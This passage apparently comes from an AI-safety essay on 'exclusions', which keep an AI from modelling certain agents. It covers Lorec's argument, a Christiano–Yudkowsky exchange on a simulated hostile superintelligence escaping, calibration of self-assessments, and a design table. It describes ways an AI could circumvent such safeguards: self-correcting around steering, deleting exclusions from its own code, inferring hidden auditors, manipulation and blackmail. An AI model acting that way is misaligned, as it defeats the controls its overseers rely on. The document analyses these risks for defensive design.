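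These corrections seem to be largely a response to the model's own irrelevant text, because even an unsteered model sometimes started over when given an off-topic opening. An exclusion might produce no such text. But McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering, so its ability to correct itself could undo a safety measure, which supports a mild version of Lorec's worry.

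None of these models could rewrite itself, whereas the AI in the story is already improving its own design in ways its creators no longer understand. A fixed AI could still work around an exclusion by reasoning with a stand-in for the excluded agent, but it couldn't delete the exclusion from its own code. So the argument against exclusions is much stronger for self-modifying AI.

Lorec calls exclusions "metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them. Such an exclusion is still good enough if the AI finishes its limited task and the designers shut it down before anything disturbs the exclusion.

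Lorec acknowledges that the post gives only one scenario and that there are many valid objections to generalising from it. One scenario can show that an exclusion might fail, but it can't show that most would or support the comparison in the title. Lorec proposes instead to align the AI's "logical immune system", its defences against manipulation by the minds it reasons about, but admits to having no idea how to do that. The post's underlying claim is still that early superintelligences will have to deal with uncertainty about where they are and who made them. If that is true, an exclusion can delay the problem, but a solution will still be needed.

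### Calibration about robustness

An older objection is that the exclusion may not be necessary. It appears below Arbital's entry on modelling distant superintelligences. A copy of the entry, *distant SIs*, attributes the objection to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the reply to Yudkowsky.

Christiano discussed the danger that an AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence that then escapes. He thought this could matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens became by far the most effective way to build a powerful one. An AI with that much computing power would surely be thinking about how to think. It would then matter whether the AI was well calibrated about its own robustness, meaning that it could accurately estimate how safely it can consider something. He argued that developers have to solve that problem anyway, so a special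 ban adds little. He also worried that raising such strange dangers without a very solid case would make it harder to get people to take seriously other dangers that only sound strange.

Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a different AI, with enough computing power and intelligence to be extremely dangerous but with preferences that keep it from using more than a fraction of them. If it thinks deeply about hostile superintelligences, it may come to contain a smaller mind without that restraint. He agreed this would not be high on his list of dangers to explain to people who were already sceptical.

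The reply answers the point about slow development, because the AI could be built for other reasons and simulate the hostile mind along the way, but it doesn't really answer the point about calibration. A limited AI that accurately judged the risk would refuse to run the simulation. It would also understand why it refused and so keep refusing as it changed, which makes this a better exclusion than one the designers impose.

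It is hard to get an AI that is calibrated about this risk. Calibration normally comes from making many estimates and finding out which were wrong. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such simulations escapes, developers would need about 3,000 trials without a single escape, and one escape might make further trials impossible. Current models' self-assessments are also unreliable. Gu and colleagues found that models that had undergone unlearning often refused a question and then answered it when asked again, and Lindsey describes failures of introspection as the norm. Until developers can show that an AI is calibrated about this risk, a rough exclusion is worth having while they try.

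Christiano's objection also covers only one of the dangers, because an AI that correctly judges how well it contains simulated minds can still be wrong about who is typing its keystrokes.

### The order of decisions

The designer should start with the harm the exclusion is meant to prevent, then ask what the AI would need to infer before that harm could happen. The answer sets the highest grade of reconstruction the designer can tolerate and often rules out some options.

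| Reason for the exclusion | Highest tolerable grade | First response to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an audit independent | Anomaly noticed | Remove the records that reveal the auditors' judgement |
| Preventing manipulation of people | Number and place of sources estimated | Supply a crude permitted variable |
| Preventing coerced explanations | Cause taken for an agent | Avoid preferences about the hidden causes of inputs |
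| Preventing blackmail | Agent identified | Narrow the task and check plans for responses to imagined threats |
| Preventing mindcrime or the escape of a simulated mind | Any grade, if the model has little detail | Limit the detail of every model of a mind |

These limits leave no margin for error, so a designer who is unsure of the tests should aim one grade lower. The designer can leave the leak unfixed if the AI can't reach the forbidden grade, or if the tests suggest that it hasn't reached that grade and its data give it little reason to do so.

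If the AI can infer the excluded agents, the designer next needs to determine whether it would do so from data or by argument. Editing records only helps against inference from data. To guard against inference by argument, the designer has to rely on a narrow task, a restricted set of models, or a system that stays safe even if it believes the agents exist. An AI that can rewrite itself needs to be safe with that belief in either case, because it may remove the other protections.

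Suppose the reserve's designer wants to prevent the AI from manipulating people, and can therefore accept the AI estimating how many disturbances there are and where. With two herds and no patrol log, the data can't distinguish poachers from storms, so the designer doesn't need to change anything. With ten herds and the log, a poacher hypothesis that starts 20 bits behind catches up in about 80 patrol nights. The designer could then let the permitted switch depend on patrols, without losing accuracy on these records, and repeat the tests before giving the AI new records.
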